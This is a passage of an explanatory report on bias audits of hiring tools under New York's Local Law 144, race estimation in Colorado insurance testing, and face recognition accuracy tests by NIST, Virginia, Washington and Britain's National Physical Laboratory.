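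These errors can hide discrimination. Suppose that an insurer accepts 50% of white applicants and 37.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 30% of the people whom the method labels Black are actually white, and 5% of those it labels white are actually Black, the measured rates will be about 49.4% for white applicants and 41.3% for Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.84, which is above four-fifths, even though the insurer's decisions are the same. This example assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets cover. But the method is more likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in rich, mostly white areas, and they may also be more likely to get cover. If so, the Black applicants it labels correctly will have a lower acceptance rate than Black applicants as a whole, and the measured gap may be too large.

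The law firm Debevoise warned in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that estimating race in this way "introduces a significant error rate into the analysis". The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented its own version of the testing rules in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

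Colorado has still not adopted either version. It has extended a separate regulation, on how insurers must govern these systems, from life insurance to car and health insurance. That regulation requires an annual report describing the insurer's testing, but the state had not yet specified the tests, a problem that the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* addressed. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the regulator reissued the bulletin in June 2026, and that insurers may omit the description until the regulator adopts testing rules. The draft has therefore produced no results that would show how well estimated race works in a mandated test.

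Estimating applicants' race would probably be better than nothing in hiring audits where most applicants' race is unknown, provided that the auditor first measured the error. Many tools have some applicants who stated their race. An auditor could estimate race for those applicants, check how often the estimates were wrong, and publish a range instead of a single ratio. That check would be less reliable if people who withhold their race differ from those who state it.

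### Scores above the median

For tools that only score applicants, the auditor compares what share of each group scored above the median, as if the employer advanced half of its applicants. But employers set their own cut-offs, and one with hundreds of applications for each job may interview only the few applicants with the highest scores.

The ratio at the median can be very different from the ratio near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48/52 = 0.92. But if the top tenth of applicants is 14 men and 6 women, and the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio is 6/14 = 0.43. With so few people, a gap of this size could just about be chance, but with ten times as many applicants in the same proportions it almost certainly would not be, and the audit would still show 0.92.

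Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Local Law 144* before the city began to enforce the law. They worked at Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the published audit reports. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out (a standard deviation of 14, compared with 6). Half of each group scores above 50, so the city's impact ratio is exactly 1. Yet 14% of the more varied group scores above 65, compared with 0.6% of the other. A cut-off of 65 would therefore disadvantage the less varied group, while a low cut-off would disadvantage the more varied group, because it also has more of the lowest scores.

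The city's first draft of the rules had an even weaker measure, the ratio of the groups' average scores. Filippi and colleagues found that it almost never indicated bias, even in clear cases. They proposed two alternatives that take in every possible cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a proportion p of all applicants, so that R(0.5) is the city's ratio. The first measure, AucDI, is the average of R(p) over all cut-offs:

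AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) π(p) dp

Here π(p) is a weight, which can be the same for every cut-off or higher for those employers are likely to use. The second measure, PfDI, is the proportion of cut-offs, with the same weights, at which R(p) is at least 0.8. The researchers suggested treating a value below 0.8 on either measure as a warning.

They then compared the measures on real data from a recruitment company, with ten models and 77,460 candidates of known race and sex. The company advanced candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100, so the researchers could calculate the ratios that had actually applied. With ten models and two characteristics there were 20 cases. In 16 of them, the median and the real cut-off led to the same verdict under the four-fifths rule for every group. These are the groups that account for the other four:

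| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

In three of the four cases the median missed a ratio below 0.8, and in the fourth it gave a false alarm. The first case matters little, since the two ratios are nearly the same and fall on either side of 0.8. The new measures were also wrong for some models. With equal weights, AucDI missed the problem in models 3 and 5, and PfDI gave the same false alarm as the median in model 2. The median did reasonably well overall, probably because this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. It would be a worse guide for an employer that selects only the top few per cent.

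Filippi and colleagues agree that when an employer uses a known cut-off, the auditor should simply calculate the ratio at that cut-off. The new measures are more useful for a vendor whose customers choose different cut-offs. But a graph of the ratio at every cut-off, which the researchers also drew, would be even better, because each employer could look up the ratio for the cut-off it uses.

### Gaps in individual jobs

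In June 2026 the trade magazine Human Resources Director published *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), an article about a Stanford study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor could not veto or edit the research.

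Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treat a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They believe that employers are very likely to reject applicants who aren't recommended, though the researchers could not observe the final decisions.

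They first pooled all the applications and calculated one impact ratio for each racial group, as the vendor's own researchers had done in an earlier study. Every ratio was above 0.8. They then examined each position separately, in line with the federal hiring guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

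| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The positions with adverse impact received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates and 14.7% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended these candidates at the same rate as the most selected group for each position, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced. The magazine and the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, both give the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied for at least one such position is 30.7%.

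A pooled ratio can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply to each. At the warehouse the tool recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants, and at the bank it recommends 30 Black and 50 white applicants. In total it recommends 110 people from each group, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, but at the bank the ratio for Black applicants is 30/50 = 0.6.

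The headline slightly overstates the study. The data end before New York began enforcing its law, and the tool "passed" in the researchers' pooled calculation. But the city's example of an audit with data from several employers appears to merge all their applicants, so an auditor who followed it could report the pooled figures. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the published audits, so readers usually can't check whether results differ between jobs.

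The study is also limited to one vendor, whose games may produce different gaps from software that reads résumés. Only 16% of the applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so the results are not a count of violations of US law. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their figures too low, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race. As with the New York audits, the effect of the missing data depends on whose race is missing.

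Still, the difference between the pooled and separate results is too large to be due to chance in small samples. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Auditors who report results by job should apply a similar correction, since a vendor with hundreds of positions will always have a few low ratios by chance.

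The researchers also found that 10% of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them, a harm that comparisons between groups cannot reveal. The models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, so if their decisions had been independent, only about 3% of people would have been rejected all four times. The actual share was higher partly because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other employers. If the people rejected every time are spread evenly across races and sexes, every impact ratio will be 1.

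### Excluded groups and untested traits

Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and 20% of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined were missing under this rule. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports that six of the 14 combinations of race and sex each make up less than 2% of New York City's population: men and women who are Native American or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or of two or more races. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas sells software for these audits, would abolish the rule.

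The city let audits omit small groups because a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable. But reliability depends on the number of people in the group, and the rule is based only on the group's share of all applicants. A vendor with 100,000 applicants may therefore omit a group of 1,900, which is more than enough for a reliable ratio, while an employer with 200 applicants must publish a ratio for a group of four. A minimum number of applicants would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

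Nearly all auditors tested only the characteristics that the law lists, according to Gerchick and colleagues, so the audits don't show whether a tool disadvantages people who are older, disabled or pregnant. The federal case against iTutorGroup, which Wright and colleagues describe as the first over algorithmic bias in hiring, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit of such software could show no disparities. In a pending lawsuit against the software company Workday, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability after being rejected for more than 100 jobs, and of these, a bias audit would cover only race.

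Age would be fairly easy to add, because many employers could estimate applicants' ages from their work histories or ask for them in a separate form. Disability is harder to add because US law generally bars employers from asking about it before making a job offer. An average for all disabled applicants could also hide that a video interview tool works badly for people with a speech impairment. Auditors would learn more by having people with particular disabilities try the tool and report where it fails them.

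### Job performance

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that equal impact ratios are no evidence that a tool judges qualifications accurately. The pymetrics models, for example, learn to recognise people who play the games as an employer's current staff do, and those staff may have been hired for reasons unrelated to how well they perform. The models might still pick good workers, but Bommasani and colleagues could not tell, even with millions of real scores, because they had no measure of applicants' quality. They also could not tell whether a different model would have served the employers equally well with smaller racial gaps, which can matter in a discrimination case.

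An audit of a tool also covers only one stage of hiring. Recruiters may correct or worsen a gap that the software creates, and the audit doesn't record who finally received a job offer. Comparing the scores of the people an employer hired with their later performance would be a limited test of the software's predictions, because few of them will have had low scores. A better test would be to also interview a random sample of low scorers, without telling the interviewers which candidates scored low. If the low scorers do as well as the high scorers, the tool is rejecting people for no good reason, whatever its impact ratios.

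## Who chooses the data in hiring audits?

Employers, vendors and auditors choose the data in New York's hiring audits, and readers of the published results can seldom tell which data they chose. Local Law 144 sets the formula for the impact ratio but largely leaves open whose applicants to count, which months and jobs to cover, and sometimes whether to use data from real applicants. Each of these choices can change the ratio, so anyone who wants a high ratio can try several options.

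### The choices the law leaves open

An employer with enough historical data (the records of real applicants) for an audit of its own may still use data pooled with other employers, as long as it gives the auditor its own records. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the example of an employer that has used a tool for three years. The rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the pool.

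The employers in a pool don't have to be hiring for similar jobs either, according to the department's FAQ, so a law firm could rely on an audit based mostly on restaurant applicants. The city also has no rule about when or where the data must come from, although an audit that covers only one region or period should include the reason.

Vendors make many of these choices because they often hold the records. In the city's example of an audit, the employer asks its vendor for one, and the vendor gives the auditor records it has collected from several customers. *Auditing Work* reports that one auditor considered getting vendors to cooperate among the biggest obstacles to compliance. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had kept them from the data they needed. Auditors often work through an interface or database that gives them only part of the records,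 so they can check the arithmetic but may not know what the vendor left out.

| Choice | What the city requires | Who decides in practice | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own or pooled records | Either, if the employer contributes its records or has never used the tool | Employer and vendor | The source of the data, but often not the employer's share |
| Real or test data | Real data, unless there are too few for a statistically significant audit | Auditor, based on what the employer and vendor supply | The reason for using test data and how someone produced them, if the auditor follows the rules |
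| Period | No rule | Whoever extracts the records, usually the vendor or employer | The dates, in some audits |
| Jobs and places | No rule | Vendor or employer | The job, in 38% of audits |
| Cut-off | The median, for tools that give scores | Employer in real hiring, auditor in the audit | The cut-off in the audit, but rarely the employer's own |
| Version of the software | No rule | Vendor | Usually nothing |

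When a tool sorts applicants into tiers instead of giving scores, the auditor has some choice over which tiers count as selected. An audit of HireVue's software for the retailer Burlington compared the top tier with the other two, and the top two tiers with the bottom one. If an audit gave only one of these comparisons, readers would not know the result of the other.

### Invented and repeated results

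Of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used.

The test data varied widely in quality. In a 2024 audit from Landed and Conductor AI, the applicants' scores came from a Python random number generator, not from the hiring tool. If the auditor drew every group's scores from the same range, about half of each group would have scored above the median and every impact ratio would have been close to 1, however biased the tool was.

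An audit of HackerRank's image analysis tool used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. This could happen honestly if the auditor gave each group the same mix of easy cases and the tool got them all right, but then the audit doesn't test how the tool handles harder ones. The vendor Beamery's audit also relied entirely on test data, and it came with a dashboard that could mark results green, yellow or red and marked them all green.

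One problem with historical data is that several employers posted results identical to those of other employers, which Gerchick and colleagues call silent duplicates. The researchers looked for results with the same tool, group and number of applicants, and usually the same impact ratio and dates. They found matches among DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. For example, some of Pfizer's results by sex matched Burlington's results for interns and new graduates.

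The researchers could not establish the cause, but pooling is the most likely explanation. Two employers might both have three applicants from a small group by coincidence, but they are very unlikely to have the same figures for all their male and female applicants. Sharing an audit this way is legal. But someone who applied to Pfizer and looked up its audit was probably reading about applicants to many companies, and could not tell how many of them had applied to Pfizer.

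Some employers and vendors also seem to have reused old data. The law requires a new audit every year, but not new data. HackerRank's 2024 audit of its plagiarism detector appeared to cover the same period as its 2023 audit. RippleMatch, another vendor, used more recent data the second time, and Paradox combined newer data with older. Repeating a calculation on the same records might catch an arithmetic error but can't show whether the tool now treats people differently, which is the main reason for testing every year.

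Even when the data are new, one year's results are hard to compare with the next. The audits generally don't identify the software version, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of them, although the law requires employers to publish it. If a ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.85, the vendor may have improved the tool, different people may have applied, or someone may have picked records that raise the ratio.

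### How a pool can hide an employer's results

Suppose two employers use the same tool. Employer A is large and selects the same share of both groups. Employer B is small and selects half of the first group and a quarter of the second.

| | Applicants in each group | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 | Impact ratio for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
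| Employer B | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 1,100 | 550 | 525 | 0.95 |

Both employers may publish the pooled ratio of 0.95. Employer B then appears to treat both groups almost equally, although applicants from the second group are half as likely to succeed there as those from the first. This can happen even if no other employer favours the second group, as long as Employer A is large.

A doesn't have to be much larger than B. If A had 150 applicants in each group, the pooled ratio would be (75 + 25)/(75 + 50) = 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If A had 1,000 applicants in each group, the pool could include six employers like B and still have a ratio of 0.81. Six of the seven employers would have a ratio of 0.5, and none of their audits would show that.

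Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist at any employer. Suppose employer C selects 60% of its male applicants and 60% of its female applicants, while employer D selects 10% of each. C has 900 male and 100 female applicants, and D has 100 male and 900 female applicants. Together they select 550 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, so the pooled impact ratio for women is 0.27. An employer that selects men and women at equal rates therefore also has a reason to want its own figures published.

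### Trying datasets until one passes

An employer that can choose its data can also calculate the ratio several times and publish the best result. This is similar to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses or datasets until one gives a statistically significant result, and reports only that one. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) gives the example of an economist who tests the same hypothesis on several separate groups of students and reports the most significant result. An employer could do the same with its regional offices, except that it would be hoping to find no effect.

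Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, so its true impact ratio is 0.7. In a random sample of 200 men and 200 women, the ratio has about a 13% chance of reaching 0.8 or higher by luck. If an employer has ten separate samples of that size, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is about 75% (1 − 0.87^10). The employer could publish only the results from that sample, and every figure would be accurate. Getting all the ratios for race and sex above 0.8 at once would be harder, but choosing among samples would still improve the published results.

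Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, showed that choosing among test results can make a model look much fairer than it is. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between the shares of men and women that a model approves. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but in the round where its gap was smallest, it looked like the fairest of the four.

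| Type of model | Average gap over ten rounds (percentage points) | Gap in the round that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

The same pattern appeared in a German credit dataset, where logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points but a gap of only 0.8 points in its best round.

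The choice of place matters too. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested the models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then tested them on data from a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest had the smallest gap in the county, but the support vector machine had the smallest in the rural area. This is relevant to New York because the mix of groups in some published audits makes Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants were not from the city.

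These experiments used loans rather than job applications, and they show what is possible, not what any employer has done. The evidence about real audits is only indirect. One auditor said in *Auditing Work* that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that their own firm would never do so. Another said that some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after the first results suggested a problem. These clients may simply have been worried about confidentiality. But if only bad results lead to a second test with more data, unlucky results will be corrected more often than lucky ones, and the published ratios will be too high on average.

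Vendors can also choose among versions of their software. This is often good, because a law against bias should encourage them to try several versions and sell the one with the smallest gaps. But if a vendor uses the same applicants to choose a version and to audit it, the audit will usually understate the gaps, because the chosen version's results on those applicants were partly luck. A vendor can avoid this by auditing the chosen version on new applicants.

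*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how people can search among measures of fairness for one that makes a system look good. New York prevents much of this by prescribing the impact ratio. But outsiders have little hope of telling from the published figures whether someone chose a dataset because it gave a favourable result. Even in science, where published papers contain thousands of p-values to analyse, *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* shows that a common type of statistical check can't detect some forms of p-hacking.

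### The case for pooled and test data

Small employers have a good reason to pool their data. If a company assesses 60 applicants a year and divides them into 14 combinations of race and sex, it will have about four in each, so its ratios would be mostly noise. Pooled data can show whether the tool tends to disadvantage a group across many employers, which is also useful to a company considering buying the tool.

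Pooling also protects privacy. If only one Native Hawaiian woman applied to an employer, anyone who knows her can infer from a 0% selection rate in its audit that the tool rejected her. The city's exemption for small groups doesn't solve this, because the summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

But neither argument justifies letting a large employer publish only pooled results. Even employer B in the example, with 200 applicants, has enough data to show a problem. If it treated both groups equally, a gap as large as 50% versus 25% would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Small employers could publish their own results for broad groups, with a margin of error, and use pooled results for narrower ones.

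Test data are useful for a tool that nobody has used yet, and they don't require anyone to hand over real people's applications. They also let an auditor submit two résumés that differ only in the name, one more common among white people and the other among Black people, and see whether the score changes, which historical data don't allow. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, uses invented profiles in this way. If the decision changes when only the name does, the name must have caused it, whereas a low impact ratio can have many causes.

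The benchmark's developers nevertheless describe it as a pre-deployment screen, not a substitute for an audit, and say a good result is necessary but not sufficient. A tool could ignore names and still reject more women because it penalises career breaks, and the test will miss this if the invented men and women have identical careers.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least have black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and see the system's outputs. Auditors then don't depend on records the vendor selected, and the results are clearly due to the system itself. This is a strong argument for test data that an auditor runs through the real tool, but it doesn't support random scores.

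The city says it left test data unregulated to allow flexibility while best practices develop. It also lets employers use test data if they lack the demographic information for a statistically significant audit, so an employer that never asks applicants their race or sex may be able to avoid an audit of its real decisions. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. If the client assigned a sex to each applicant at random, the impact ratio would be close to 1 whatever the tool did.

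### Ways to limit the choice

The simplest remedy is a fixed rule about which applicants to include. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that audits use only data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York City. This would stop employers from reusing old periods or picking a favourable region. It would also leave small employers with very few applicants in their data. The city could let them add earlier months one at a time until they reached a set minimum, and pool their data only if they still had too few.

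A larger minimum sample would also reduce the effect of luck. In the earlier example of a tool with a true ratio of 0.7, the chance of a misleading result falls from 13% to well under 0.1% if the sample has 2,000 men and 2,000 women instead of 200 of each. But a large sample does not protect against someone choosing a region where the tool works better.

Employers in a pooled audit could disclose their share of the data. Employer B would have to say that it supplied 9% of the applicants, so readers would know not to rely on the pooled ratio. B should also have to publish its own ratio of 0.5, which readers couldn't learn from its share alone. Vendors might object that customers could work out each other's results. In a pool of two, B can subtract its own figures from the totals to get A's. This is much less of a problem when the pool includes dozens of employers.

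Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every audit give, in machine-readable form, the tool's version number, the date it was first used and the period the data covers. They also want auditors to explain in detail how they collected, combined and filtered the data. This would take little work, since whoever prepares the data should already know these things, and it would let readers spot a reused period or an outdated version. But it would not reveal how many other datasets someone tried first.

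Advance registration could deal with that. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests before running them and document every analysis. *Screening p-Hackers* (2021) notes that registration is a remedy for experiments, where researchers can describe their methods before collecting data, but that studies of existing data present a different challenge. Hiring audits use existing data, so a vendor could calculate the ratios privately and then register the plan that gave the best one. To prevent this, the employer and auditor would have to file their plan before the audit year began, when nobody knew who would apply. The plan would specify the jobs, the cut-off and the rules for excluding applicants. If the vendor updated the software during the year, the auditor could report the results for each version separately.

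Someone would still have to compare the plan with the audit. New York City doesn't collect the audits, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators examine a small random share of audited systems in depth, running each system alongside its developers and auditors to verify the data. A fixed sampling rule would make these checks much easier, because the inspector could ask the vendor for every applicant from the past year and see whether the totals matched.

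## Does testing face recognition on outside data work better?

Testing on outside data stops vendors and deployers from picking favourable cases, as they can in hiring audits, but it seldom shows how well a police force's own searches work. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition algorithms on photographs that vendors never see. Under a rule that expired in July 2026, Virginia used NIST's scores to decide which software its police could use. Washington State requires vendors to let outsiders test the systems its agencies use, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The most informative results come from Britain, where a national laboratory tested the algorithm that police use to search custody photographs. At some settings, the algorithm returned false matches far more often for Black women than for white men.

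### False matches and missed matches

A face recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The system's owner sets a threshold, and if the score reaches it, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The missed match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it.

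Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Suppose two strangers who look alike score 0.75, and a blurred image of a wanted man scores 0.72 against his own police photograph. A threshold of 0.8 rejects both pairs and misses the wanted man, while a threshold of 0.7 accepts both and falsely matches the strangers. An error rate means little unless the tester also gives the threshold and the other error rate.

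Police mostly use the technology to search a database for an unknown person. A false positive occurs when they search for someone who isn't in the database and the system returns somebody else above the threshold. A larger database gives more opportunities for this. If every comparison has the same independent chance f of a false match, the false positive rate for a database of N photographs is:

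1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, the rate is about 10% for 100,000 photographs and 63% for a million. Some search algorithms don't follow this formula, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes, so testers have to measure those algorithms' error rates directly.

The same threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. If developers train an algorithm on too few faces from a group, it may give higher similarity scores to photos of two different people from that group, which leads to more false matches even when the photos are perfect. Missed matches depend more on photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people will photograph their faces at an angle. A system usually can't correct for these differences by changing its threshold from person to person.

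### NIST's hidden photographs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps its test photographs secret, or "sequestered". Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it without needing to know how it works. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's work, Grother (2026) described the tests as free, regular and open to developers worldwide, but not as a certification.

Secrecy matters because a developer with the test photographs could train its software on them. The software would then score well on those faces but might do much worse on others. Secrecy also lets NIST compare hundreds of algorithms on the same photographs and reuse those photographs when developers submit new versions. Developers can still learn a little from each score, but much less than they could from the photographs.

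In 2019 NIST published a study comparing face recognition error rates across demographic groups, using 18.27 million images from government databases. Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups, according to the announcement reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019).

The gaps have not disappeared. In June 2026 Grother presented false match rates for an algorithm by the company Innovatrics, all at one threshold. These are the rates for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country:

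| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

Two men born in Ghana were thus about 15 times as likely to match falsely as two men born in Poland. In a database of 10,000 young men from one of these countries, a search for another man from the same country would return about six false matches on average for Ghana and 0.4 for Poland. An operator could greatly reduce both numbers by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more true matches.

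NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) also describes a search test, in which NIST searches a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs using 858,098 good-quality photographs of the kind people supply for visas. NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. In one example, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is 19 times as high.

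The make-up of the database affects these gaps. It includes about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. If most false matches are between women from the same region, an East Asian woman has more than three times as many chances of a false match as an East European woman, and a West African woman has fewer than half as many. Adjusting for this changes the gap from 200 times to roughly 60 for East Asian women, and from 19 times to roughly 50 for West African women. The calculation is approximate because some people have more photographs in the database than others. But it shows why NIST warns that these rates don't apply to other databases, and recommends using them only to compare algorithms on this one.

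### Virginia's 98% rule

Virginia turned NIST's voluntary tests into a legal requirement. In 2021 the state barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to VPAP's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021). A 2022 act then permitted this if the algorithm had at least 98% "true positives" on one or more relevant NIST datasets, and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors also had to supply new NIST results every year. The same conditions applied to the State Police under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*.

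A true positive is a correct match, so the 98% requirement limited only missed matches. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes the requirement as 98% "across all demographic groups", but the statute did not require 98% for each group. The law review article *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticised the act for accepting a good score on a single dataset.

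State officials applied a somewhat stricter test. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required 98% on at least five datasets for comparing pairs of photographs, or on at least three for searches. For searches, officials looked at how often the correct person was the top result, with no threshold. Without a threshold, a system always returns somebody. An algorithm could therefore score 100% on this measure and still return a stranger with a high similarity score whenever the person searched for wasn't in the database. The directive gave no number for "minimal" variation between groups. Its list of approved software included two later versions of the Innovatrics algorithm in Grother's example, though these may have smaller gaps between groups.

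NIST also tests the software that a developer submits, which may not be the version that police use. The directive told police to check with their vendor that the two were the same. The State Police reported in 2022 that their algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance, which could make these checks hard to keep up.

The rule produced almost no evidence about police use. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus forces and received 154 usable replies. Three forces said they had used the technology. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, which the law allowed, and the third had not known that it had to report. The others most often said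 that they lacked the money or had never considered it. The State Police owned a system but reported no searches, and stopped using it in March 2024.

The 2022 act expired on July 1, 2026. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has returned to its 2021 wording, which contains no accuracy score and bars them from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly permits it. The 2021 act also covered local police, so they are presumably under the same ban again.

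### Washington's interface for outside testers

Washington's law is more ambitious, because it covers the systems that agencies use. Before an agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must test the system in operational conditions. It must also write an accountability report, which it can finalise only after a public comment period and at least three community meetings. In the report, the agency must explain how it will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%, but the legislature did not specify which error rate this means, at what threshold or for which group.

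Vendors must provide an interface for independent tests. In principle, this solves the problem of who chooses the test data, because neither the agency nor the vendor picks the photographs.

The law names no tester, provides no budget, and doesn't require agencies to supply photographs. The vendor chooses the type of interface and only has to allow "legitimate, independent, and reasonable" tests, which gives it some room to object to a tester. The law sets no penalty for a vendor that misses the 90-day deadline for reducing unfair differences between groups. Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* (2020) also pointed out that the law has no enforcement mechanism if an agency responds inadequately to a test.

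A tester who finds a problem must give the vendor the method and data in enough detail to reproduce the whole test. This helps an honest vendor find the fault, and it protects vendors from badly designed tests. But the vendor can then adjust its software until it handles those faces correctly, so a second test on the same photographs would not show whether it had improved for anyone else. The tester could collect twice as many faces as needed and keep half for checking the vendor's correction, but that would double the cost of a test that already has no funding. The people in the photographs would also have to agree to share them with a face recognition company.

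There is little sign that the law has led to any testing. No independent test or 90-day plan under it seems to have become public. WaTech, the state's technology agency, has a page for state agencies' notices and reports, but it is unclear whether any agency has filed a notice of intent. Cities and counties publish theirs separately, so a full count would mean searching hundreds of websites, as in New York.

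Few filings would not necessarily mean that agencies were breaking the law. The reporting duty didn't apply to contracts already in force in July 2021 until the agency renewed or extended them. The law also exempts the state's driver licensing department and some uses that federal rules require. *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, guidance from MRSC, a non-profit that advises Washington's local governments, noted in 2020 that Amazon, IBM, Google and Microsoft had just said they would not supply police with the technology. Some agencies may also have decided that holding three public meetings was too much trouble and gone without the technology.

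### Britain's test of the police database

Britain has produced better evidence without a testing mandate of this kind. Police there can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office provides the system and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the algorithm, which comes from the company Cognitec. The test was meant to help forces check that they were meeting their general legal duty to consider equality, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025).

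The National Physical Laboratory reused a dataset from its earlier test of another police algorithm, NEC's NeoFace. According to the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the dataset contains photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, with some teenagers from the police cadets. Photographers took pictures in the style of custody photographs, with a smartphone and with ordinary cameras, and the volunteers took selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women). It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer in the database and 3,914 without.

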